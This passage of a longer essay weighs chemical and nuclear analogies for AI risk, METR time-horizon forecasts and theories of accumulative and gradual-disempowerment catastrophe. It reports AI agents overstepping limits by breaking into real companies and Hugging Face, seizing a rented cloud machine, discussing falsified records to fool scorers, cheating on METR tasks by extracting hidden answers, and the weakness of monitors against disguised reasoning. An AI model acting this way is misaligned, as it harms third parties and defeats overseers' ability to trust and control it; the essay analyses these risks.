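These incidents are the reverse of what Karnofsky fears, which is that a system will behave well because it recognises a test. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Anthropic's models attacked real companies while wrongly assuming that they were still in a simulation. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, adds that the three models reacted differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. So a model can do harm outside a test without planning to harm anybody, because it has learned what is acceptable inside one.

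The rate of one in 47,000 is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, because it depends on how many of the runs gave a model both a way out and a reason to use it. It also includes only the cases that Anthropic's reviewers found. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

### What the incidents show about goals

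Neither company's incidents show that the agents wanted power or meant to hurt people. In the cases METR saw, agents that discussed falsifying their records wanted to fool the automated scorer. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst examples, an agent proposed a harmful software change under a misleading description. But a record that fools a scorer can also fool a person, even if the agent didn't intend it to.

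The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their circumstances. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Some agents read the messages about Hugging Face, called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so being stuck probably caused much of the behaviour.

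The break-in shows that AI systems can pursue an ordinary aim for days, by means that nobody authorised, while noting in their own reasoning that those means are out of bounds. That is enough to show a difference from chemicals, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires a system whose aims persist across many situations and put it in conflict with people in general. Their argument depends on how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and METR's investigation covered neither question.

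OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that known methods of control would have prevented it. But OpenAI had improved the monitor with this incident in mind, so detecting it in retrospect was easier than detecting a new incident would be. The monitor also reads the agents' written reasoning, which these agents showed no sign of disguising. A future agent that did disguise its reasoning would be much harder to catch.

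### Nielsen's reply: the danger is the power

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks people pay too much attention to whether an AI system might go rogue. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the text of a talk, he argues that the central danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever or whatever controls it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A deep understanding of nature is dual-use. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons.
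2. There may be some cheap, simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Nielsen calls this a "recipe for ruin", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the idea that one exists the vulnerable world hypothesis.
3. Superintelligence would help people find such a recipe sooner, and they would need far less skill and money to use it.
4. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests won't prevent this for long, because other people will build or modify models that don't refuse.

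On this account, the comparison with chemistry still holds, because a model that explains how to make a weapon can be as passive as a flask, and the danger comes from the person who asked.

Nielsen's example of people who might ask is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the end of the world. It had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training. The cult made the nerve agent sarin, and Nielsen quotes a historian's statement that police found enough to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens, partly because the cult lacked skills that a capable AI system could supply, and partly because it is difficult to get a poison to millions of people. Better advice would reduce that difficulty but not remove it.

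Attacks of this kind have also been very rare. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, and discusses the practical laboratory skill that written instructions don't teach. If attacks are rare mainly because hardly anyone wants to commit mass murder, making it easier may not lead to many more attempts. Nielsen answers that a great many people want power over others, and that competition for it could push them towards dangerous technologies even if they don't want the world to end.

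Some direct evidence supports the fourth step. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. This shows that refusals are cheap to remove, but not that the model's help would have been enough to obtain the virus.

Nielsen concludes that much alignment research may do more harm than good. For instance, training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to be a popular product, and its success helped to start a race towards superintelligence. Soares also thinks that alignment research makes AI more powerful, but he expects this to happen through better understanding of how models work rather than through sales.

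In June 2025 Nielsen added a critique of his own talk, partly because readers thought he was against aligning AI. He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer who hopes to reach the Olympics. Stronger arms probably help, but a swimmer who trains nothing else will eventually get worse. He would prefer more work on government and on defences outside the AI companies, but admits he doesn't see a complete route to safety this way.

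He is right that a catastrophe doesn't require a rogue system, but whether a system can go rogue affects the remedy more than he allows. Britain's explosives law of 1883 threatened bombers with prison, and fear of retaliation probably helped to keep gas off most battlefields after 1918. These threats work on people who have something to lose. Nobody can imprison an AI agent, and it is unclear what retaliation against one would mean. A government can rely heavily on law and deterrence if it expects only human misuse, but if it also expects AI systems to act by themselves, it needs ways to stop them directly.

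The July break-in fits both views. Nobody ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face, but a criminal who wanted to attack it would have found them extremely useful.

### Chimpanzees, viruses and other substitutes

Anyone who finds chemicals too passive to compare with AI could choose something alive instead. People who fear AI have compared it with alien species, baby chimpanzees and engineered viruses. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that most such analogies are no better supported than the ones their users reject.

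Barnett criticises a comparison that Ajeya Cotra, who later worked on METR's investigation, repeated in an interview. People who raise a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee may find it charming, but the adult can tear their faces off. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever, since people don't design dogs' minds either, and dogs mostly turn out well. The chimpanzee example shows that early good behaviour can be misleading, but not that it probably will be with AI. He objects in a similar way to comparing AI training with evolution, as Soares does, because how a person learns during their lifetime would be at least as natural a parallel.

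Barnett objects when people use analogies as evidence without looking for all the relevant cases, including those that point the other way. He doesn't object to analogies that only explain an idea, but he would rather people argued directly about how AI systems work. He expects developers to shape, inspect and select AI systems, and he expects those systems to fit into society gradually. One reader replied that this forecast is also informal reasoning from the past. Another suggested that anyone who offers an analogy should also give a plausible rival and explain why the first fits better.

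The second suggestion works well here. The agents that broke into Hugging Face don't closely resemble either a retriever or a chimpanzee. Unlike most retrievers, they did serious damage. But they did it while trying to pass a test that people had set them, and chimpanzees don't usually attack while trying to do a task people gave them.

Disease-causing microbes look like a compromise between chemicals and agents, since they multiply and can evolve to get round a vaccine, though they don't plan. David Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, gives three reasons to be careful with this comparison as well:

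- **Targets.** A human pathogen attacks bodies, which change slowly and have evolved defences. An AI system could also attack computers, infrastructure, courts and governments, most of which nobody built to withstand it.
- **Defences.** Health systems have decades of experience with epidemics and a great deal of money. Manheim estimated that at most a few thousand people were working on the risks of AI.
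- **Rules.** Doctors and laboratories must report certain diseases, and they know whom to tell. Manheim found no equivalent for AI. METR was still urging companies to log incidents systematically in the summer of 2026.

Only the first of these is about AI systems themselves. The other two are about how well people have prepared, which governments could change, so they support copying the rules on pathogens as much as they support rejecting the comparison.

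A commenter called Steve objected to judging whether two things are alike in general. He pointed out that he and Manheim have very similar hearts but probably different tastes in films. He argued that a difference matters only if someone's argument relies on the two things being the same in that respect. Manheim replied that people do make careless general comparisons, such as saying that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens. He accepts narrower comparisons, such as using Covid-19 to explain why it helps to intervene early when something grows exponentially.

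Steve's rule also limits the objection that AI systems can act. This is a good reply to someone who infers safety from the record of a passive product, but it doesn't address the argument that companies will resist regulation of a profitable product, as they did with leaded petrol, because that argument is about companies.

### Which inferences depend on passivity

| Inference from chemistry | Does it need AI to be passive? | Reason |
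|---|---|---|
| A product that does well in small trials is probably safe | Yes | A system may recognise a trial, or behave differently when it has more power |
| Limiting how much is in one place limits the accident | Yes | An agent may extend its own access |
| A stockpile does little harm until someone uses it | Partly | Stored model weights do nothing, but a running agent can act without an order |
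| Punishment and retaliation restrain misuse | Partly | They can restrain the people who use AI, but not an agent acting by itself |
| People can build what they don't understand | No | This concerns the builders |
| Better knowledge makes both good and harmful uses easier | No | Someone can use the knowledge even if the system only answers questions |
| Many small uses can add up to great harm | No | No single system has to intend the total |

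The second row affects a lesson from fertiliser, that a company can reduce the harm from an accident by limiting what an agent can reach. This is still worth doing, but a heap of fertiliser doesn't grow by itself, whereas the July agents started with very little access and obtained much more. Because an agent may be searching for gaps in the limit, the company needs to test it as it would test a defence against a human intruder.

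The objection mostly doesn't apply to export licences for AI chips, because chips are as passive as the ingredients of mustard gas and their buyers are people and companies that can be fined. But a licence records who owns a chip, and an agent that can break into other people's computers doesn't need to own any. This has already happened on a small scale. Before the July agents reached Hugging Face, they took over a machine that someone else was renting from a cloud company and used it as a base.

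## How long the step from discovery to harm takes

People who compare AI with mustard gas usually expect serious harm within a few years, while people who compare it with electricity expect its large effects to take decades. It is fairly easy to measure how long earlier technologies took to go from discovery to harm, but we can't settle the disagreement by counting forward the same length of time from the discovery of AI.

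### Intervals for gas, ammonia, dynamite and fission

| Technology | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard gas | 1822, probable first synthesis | July 1917, first use in battle | 95 |
| Mustard gas | 1860, two chemists note that it irritates or blisters | July 1917 | 57 |
| Mustard gas | 1913, the Berlin flask accident | July 1917 | 4 |
| Ammonia | 1909, Haber's tabletop apparatus | 1913, full-scale factory | 4 |
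| Ammonia | 1909 | 1917, nitrate for explosives in bulk | 8 |
| Ammonia | 1909 | 1960s, feeds about an eighth of humanity | over 50 |
| Dynamite | 1847, nitroglycerin | 1870, Franco-Prussian War | 23 |
| Dynamite | 1867, patent | 1870 | 3 |
| Nuclear fission | December 1938, discovery | August 1945, Hiroshima | under 7 |

Nuclear fission is the usual example of a short interval, though it belongs to physics rather than chemistry. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Leo Szilárd's experiments then showed that uranium could probably sustain a chain reaction, and in 1939 he enlisted Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt by letter. dynomight credits that letter with starting the Manhattan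 Project, the American programme to build the bomb. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima three weeks later, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery.

Most of the short intervals begin when people already knew what they had, but the 95-year interval for mustard gas begins with a chemist who didn't. César-Mansuète Despretz described the reaction that makes it in 1822 but never mentioned that the product was irritating. Viktor Meyer made a much purer version in 1886, and it injured his assistant. Meyer wondered whether the man was imagining his symptoms, so he had the substance tested on rabbits, and most of them died. Counted from 1886, the interval is 31 years.

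The interval for fission is also longer if counted from an earlier experiment. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and almost certainly split some of it, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. Counting from then, the interval is 11 years.

Nitroglycerin was different because its inventor, Ascanio Sobrero, knew at once that it was explosive. He found it too volatile to use and turned to its medical effects instead. Alfred Nobel first set it off reliably in 1863, with a tube of gunpowder, and needed four more years to make it safe to carry. Solving these two practical problems took most of the 23 years.

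For ammonia, the measured delay depends more on the end date chosen than on the start date. The process was supplying an army within a decade, but its pollution became a large problem only after farmers everywhere had started using the fertiliser it produced.

### Two intervals applied to AI

Anyone using the history of mustard gas to predict when AI will first do serious harm has to choose between the 95-year interval and the 4-year one, and decide when AI began. Three reasonable starting dates are 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name; 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin; and 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer.

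| AI began in | Harm after 4 years | Harm after 95 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1960 | 2051 |
| 2012 | 2016 | 2107 |
| 2017 | 2021 | 2112 |

The predictions run from 1960 to 2112. Three of them have already passed, and the other three fall after 2050. Other technologies don't narrow the range much. Fission's interval of seven years gives 1963, 2019 and 2024, and ammonia's half-century from the laboratory to mass use gives 2006, 2062 and 2067. Someone who already has a date in mind can find a starting year and an interval that produce a date close to it.

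The main problem is that the starting events differ. Despretz had the actual poison in 1822, but nobody at Dartmouth in 1956 had a machine that could hurt anyone. We would have to count the 95-year interval from when someone first built the dangerous kind of AI system, and the 4-year interval from the first injury. If the danger is superintelligence, neither has happened yet, so we can predict only that harm will come 4 or 95 years after an unknown date. If the danger is AI agents that break into companies' computers, the interval has already ended.

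The table also leaves out discoveries that never did any harm, because they have no interval to record. Nineteenth-century chemists described thousands of compounds, and armies eventually used a few dozen of them as weapons. Leaving out the rest makes harm look both certain and quick, much as a doctor would underestimate how long patients live by studying only those who had died.

### Jumps in technological progress

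History can also show how often a technology suddenly gets far ahead of its past trend. If this is common, people who expect AI to keep improving at its present rate may be badly surprised. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for such cases. One of its main authors was Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The researchers called a jump of this kind a discontinuity and measured it in years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, gives an example. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is

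200 ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years.

A jump of 10 to 100 years counted as moderate, and one of more than 100 years as large. The researchers also judged by eye whether each jump was "robust", meaning the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to really depart from it.

Researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the length of bridges to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty of the trends contained jumps of ten years or more. There were 88 such jumps in all, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. Grace (2020), summarising the project, adds another five events that caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

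Twelve of the 38 trends, about a third, had a large and robust jump at some point. The researchers went looking for jumps, so this isn't a base rate for technology in general. They began with inventions that seemed likely to have caused one, asked the public for suggestions, and preferred measures they could find data for. AI Impacts says its figures are at best a loose upper limit.

Some of the jumps also depend on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing faster than exponentially. In other cases the early records are poor. Two improvements to cotton gins in the eighteenth century look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, but this may only be because nobody recorded the earlier machines.

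Whether a trend has a large jump also seems to depend on what it measures. Of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height, 11 had a large jump. Of 6 trends that came closer to measuring what the product was for, none did. Six is a small sample, but nuclear weapons show how this difference can arise. The energy released per kilogram of explosive jumped by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, with no clear improvement in energy per dollar. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, brought a jump of more than 2,000 years of progress in the speed of a message, but it stopped working within weeks.

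AI Impacts found no sudden jump in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. It found no jump that large in image recognition with AlexNet either, though it had only two earlier years of contest results for comparison.

This is only limited reassurance, because the definition makes jumps very hard to find in a field that is already moving fast. Suppose some measure of AI ability has been doubling every seven months. Ten years at that rate is about 17 doublings, so a new model would have to be more than 100,000 times better than the last one to count as even a moderate discontinuity. AI could therefore change the world in two years while staying on trend. AI Impacts studied how smooth progress is, but the timing of harm also depends on how fast it is.

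### METR's time horizons

The best-known attempt to measure the speed of AI progress comes from METR, which also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. It asks how long a task an AI agent can complete, counting length by the time a person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hired skilled professionals to do most of its more than one hundred tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and recorded their times. Each AI agent attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which is roughly

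*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *P* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

Agents usually finish tasks much faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. It also can't do everything that an experienced employee does in two hours. METR compares its tasks with work given to a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project.

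In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the 50% horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. On the new figures, the horizon rose from one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

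Then the measurements became less reliable. In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The next month it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR (2026) reported that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR had caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. If runs with cheating count as successes, the horizon measures cheating as well as programming, but counting them as failures may miss an ability to do the task honestly.

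On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

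### Real work inside the companies

Test suites leave out work that a computer can't mark, which is a large part of most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares test results with companies' published figures about their own research. He calculates that AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on test results imply task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also thinks the gap is growing.

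OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These figures and Naam's can both be right. If we fit METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, assuming typical lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from roughly 50 minutes in March to more than two hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is not far behind METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The calculation is crude because it uses results on long tasks to infer performance on short ones. It suggests that the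 agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks but hardly any better at reliably completing short ones, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a gap between capability and reliability.

The horizon that matters depends on the harm. A company that wants to replace its researchers needs reliable agents, but a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times and use the one attempt that works.

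### Forecasts for 2027 and later

The AI Futures Project has based its forecasts partly on METR's horizons. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for the work. His reasons included new data from METR. He now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three.

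Those two choices can move the forecast by nearly two years, even starting from the same model. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, which is 500 times as long, or nine doublings. At 4 months each, they take three years, so an automated coder would arrive in early 2029. With a three-year requirement and 5.5 months per doubling, it would arrive at about the end of 2030. Kokotajlo's median is earlier than either date. The forecast also depends a good deal on whether each doubling will be quicker than the last.

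The group recognises these problems. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate from estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

Their forecasts became much shorter in November, after METR published a study of Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused around 80% of the current acceleration.

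Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the fast scenario their group published in 2025. Unless people deliberately slow down, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They say this will have arrived when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most confident of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

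The evidence behind the new forecast is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the acceleration by growth in spending and other inputs. If they are right, the acceleration will last only while companies can keep increasing their spending.

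Other people who take the danger seriously are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at a little below 50%. Unless someone tries to slow AI down, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

In broad surveys, AI researchers have usually given much later dates, often decades away. Part of the gap arises because they are generally predicting when AI will be able to do almost all human work, including that of teachers, judges and therapists, whereas the AI Futures Project's milestone covers only AI research.

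People also disagree about what happens after AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to speed up progress in other fields, so that other occupations are automated soon after. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor expects slow real-world testing to delay automation in those occupations. The figures from AI companies can't settle this because they cover only one line of work.

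None of these dates is a prediction of when AI will do harm, though a few people have made such predictions. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster that "kills very large numbers of people" within six months. Mother Jones calls the prediction that the government will be overthrown that soon an outlier, even among people who fear AI most.

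### What made the chemical intervals short

AI forecasts cover the time until someone builds a dangerous system. We can learn more from chemistry about what happens next, because several substances went unused for decades and then quickly became weapons.

War usually prompted the step from discovery to harm. Chemists had known for 57 years that mustard gas was harmful, but no army wanted it until soldiers had good gas masks. Germany switched its new ammonia factory to explosives production because the British navy had cut off its saltpetre. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In each case a government was willing to pay almost anything and to accept risks to its own workers that it would have refused in peacetime.

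Existing factories also helped. The German dye industry already made one of the main ingredients of mustard gas, so the army could use a version of Meyer's efficient method. In 1916 Wilhelm Lommel and Wilhelm Steinkopf worked out how to mass-produce the gas, and it reached the front the following summer. The British knew from July 1917 what they wanted to copy, but they used the older, less efficient reaction and took more than a year. The first mustard shells the Allies fired were captured German ones. Existing factories weren't essential, though. The Manhattan Project had to build new industries to make its uranium and plutonium, and it still finished in a few years at a cost of about two billion dollars.

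The delay also depended on whether anyone knew of a use for the discovery. Miners and military engineers had been blasting with gunpowder for centuries, so Nobel already had a market. Szilárd saw almost immediately that a chain reaction could make a bomb possible. Despretz had no reason to think anyone would want what he had made.

The last two conditions clearly hold for AI. A new model runs on much the same chips as the previous one, in data centres that already exist, and a company can offer it to hundreds of millions of people on the day it decides to. By contrast, BASF needed four years to get from Haber's apparatus to a factory. The uses of AI are also known in advance. Companies already sell AI systems that write code and do research, and criminals and armies have obvious reasons to want a machine that breaks into computers.

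War is the part of the comparison that fits AI least well. The United States and China compete over AI, as do several very rich companies, but they are still under far less pressure than the countries that used mustard gas in 1917. A company that takes a reckless risk can be sued, and it can stop without losing a war. If countries with advanced AI did go to war, the history of gas and fission suggests that they would use systems they now consider too dangerous.

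Once someone has built an AI system capable of great harm, the harm could follow in much less than the four years that passed between the flask accident and the first mustard gas attack.

How soon anyone will build such a system is a separate question. AI companies already use their models to develop the next ones, whereas none of the technologies in the table sped up its own development. Having mustard gas, for example, didn't help chemists find new gases any faster. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is about right, using models this way is already shortening the wait, and a forecaster who assumes progress will continue at its old rate will put the date too late. But if most of the acceleration comes from extra spending, the old rate may return when the money runs short.

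## Whether harm comes suddenly or builds up, and whether warnings come first

When people call the danger from AI "gradual", they may mean that AI systems improve steadily, that the harm will build up over many years, or that people will notice in time to act. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, as the chemical cases show.

| Case | How fast the ability grew | How fast the harm fell | How fast people noticed and responded |
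|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard gas | Hardly at all for decades, then about a year from a factory method to the front | Weeks | Soldiers noticed at once, but governments banned possession only in the 1990s |
| Fertiliser runoff | Decades | Decades | Decades, and the response is still partial |
| Fertiliser explosions | Decades | Seconds | At once, though unsafe storage continued |
| Leaded petrol | On sale within two years of its discovery | Decades | Experts warned by 1925, and the United States began its phase-out in the 1970s |
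| AI so far | Fast | Days for break-ins, probably years for effects on jobs and information | Days or weeks for companies, longer for governments |

Steady growth can end in sudden harm if little happens below some threshold. A store of ammonium nitrate built up one sack at a time can explode all at once. An AI system's ability to do harm could behave similarly. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row, and the system gets each step right with probability *p*. Its chance of completing the attack is *p*²⁰, which is about 1% when *p* is 0.8, 12% at 0.9, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. Someone who measured only the success rate per step would see unremarkable progress while the chance of completing the attack rose about seventyfold. Real agents can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so the figures only illustrate the shape of the curve.

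Slow harm can also be very large. Leaded petrol damaged far more people than any fertiliser explosion, though the harm it did on any one day would rarely have made the news. People took nearly half a century to act on the warnings of 1925, so having time to respond doesn't guarantee a prompt response.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes one sudden event. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this with climate change, in which each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

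Kasirzadeh treats society as a set of connected systems, chiefly the economy, politics and the military. Her catastrophe has four stages:

1. A disturbance starts somewhere, such as a fault in one AI model.
2. It spreads to whatever depends on that model.
3. The effects feed back and grow, as when one automated trader's mistake sets off other automated traders.
4. The whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

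Her example is set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and governments watch almost everybody. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilisation alone, but each makes the others harder to deal with. For instance, a government will struggle to agree on help for the unemployed if nobody trusts the figures.

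In this theory, a slow weakening ends in a sudden collapse, which Kasirzadeh likens to a glass shattering under increasing pressure.

Fertiliser runoff gives the theory some support, because a stretch of coast can absorb extra nitrogen for years before its oxygen runs out and the fish die. But the theory is about unrecoverable harm, and this kind of damage can be reversed. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, farmers along the Danube could no longer afford much fertiliser, and a huge dead zone in the Black Sea mostly disappeared within about a decade. Societies have also recovered from the Black Death and two world wars. Kasirzadeh gives a plausible account of how troubles could compound, but showing that people would never rebuild afterwards is much harder.

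### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a collapse or an AI system seizing power. People have some control over large institutions because they vote, buy things and go on strike and, less obviously, because the institutions can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end this dependence, after which voting, buying and striking would give people less control too.

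*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models an economic risk in which companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and then let it make business decisions as well. People lose their wages, and with them most of their influence as workers and customers. Eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. No single system causes this outcome, so switching one off wouldn't prevent it. The remedies in the model mostly concern how society adopts AI and provides for people.

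AI produces more and more of what people read, watch and talk to. Until now, ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them, or at least to leave them poorer than their neighbours. This check on harmful ideas weakens once machines do the work.

A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do most of the work, the government has less reason to give citizens a say, and an AI-run security service could put down a revolt.

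The three changes reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn most of the money can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media can persuade people that these changes are normal. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be global and permanent, and could lead to extinction because keeping billions of people alive takes a lot of land and energy. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, and that aligning each AI system would not be enough.

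That last claim is the most disputed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sympathetic critic, challenges it for the economy, culture and the state. It argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and if the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money will still decide what culture to buy, and those whom AI manipulates will visibly do badly, so others will be slow to copy them. Only a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and if alignment works, they can ask a truthful AI whether they are about to lose control and will have strong reasons to act on the answer. The critic expects power to become concentrated among very few people, but guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment works is about ten times less likely than either that concentration or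 a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

One of the paper's authors answered this kind of objection in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He asked whether local governments in an arms race could stop it if each had an excellent AI diplomat. They might reach a deal, or the diplomats might race to make threats they couldn't take back. He was unsure, and said his view depended on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

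Other defenders of the theory picture two rival teams. One asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other asks for the same but insists that people stay in charge. The first team wins, and its people no longer run it. This assumes that the stronger team destroys the weaker one and that keeping people in charge is a serious disadvantage. Shareholders already own companies they don't manage, so people might keep the profits and a veto with little disadvantage to their team. I therefore put more weight on the version in which a few people keep power and most lose it.

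David Duvenaud, another co-author, compares humanity with the English aristocracy in a podcast interview. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but a giant new source of wealth mostly went to others. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), used the same history to argue against the theory, because few people now regret that the aristocracy lost influence. He asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who mostly let them keep their houses and their lives, and the comparison doesn't show whether AI systems would do the same.

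*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving most of the work until later, since a slow process will give people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. Leaded petrol is a discouraging precedent for waiting. Delay could also be more harmful here than with chemical pollution, such as fertiliser runoff, which doesn't take away people's power to vote for limits on it. In the theory of Kulveit and colleagues, the harm is the loss of the means people would use to resist it, so each year of delay makes a response harder.

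### The missing opposition

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in both slow theories all make matters worse, and that none involves people seeing what is happening and resisting. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers struck, partly to get rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

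He also doubts that AI will spread the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party closely controls both companies and public debate. A loss of power that is "global and permanent" would have to happen under all these systems.

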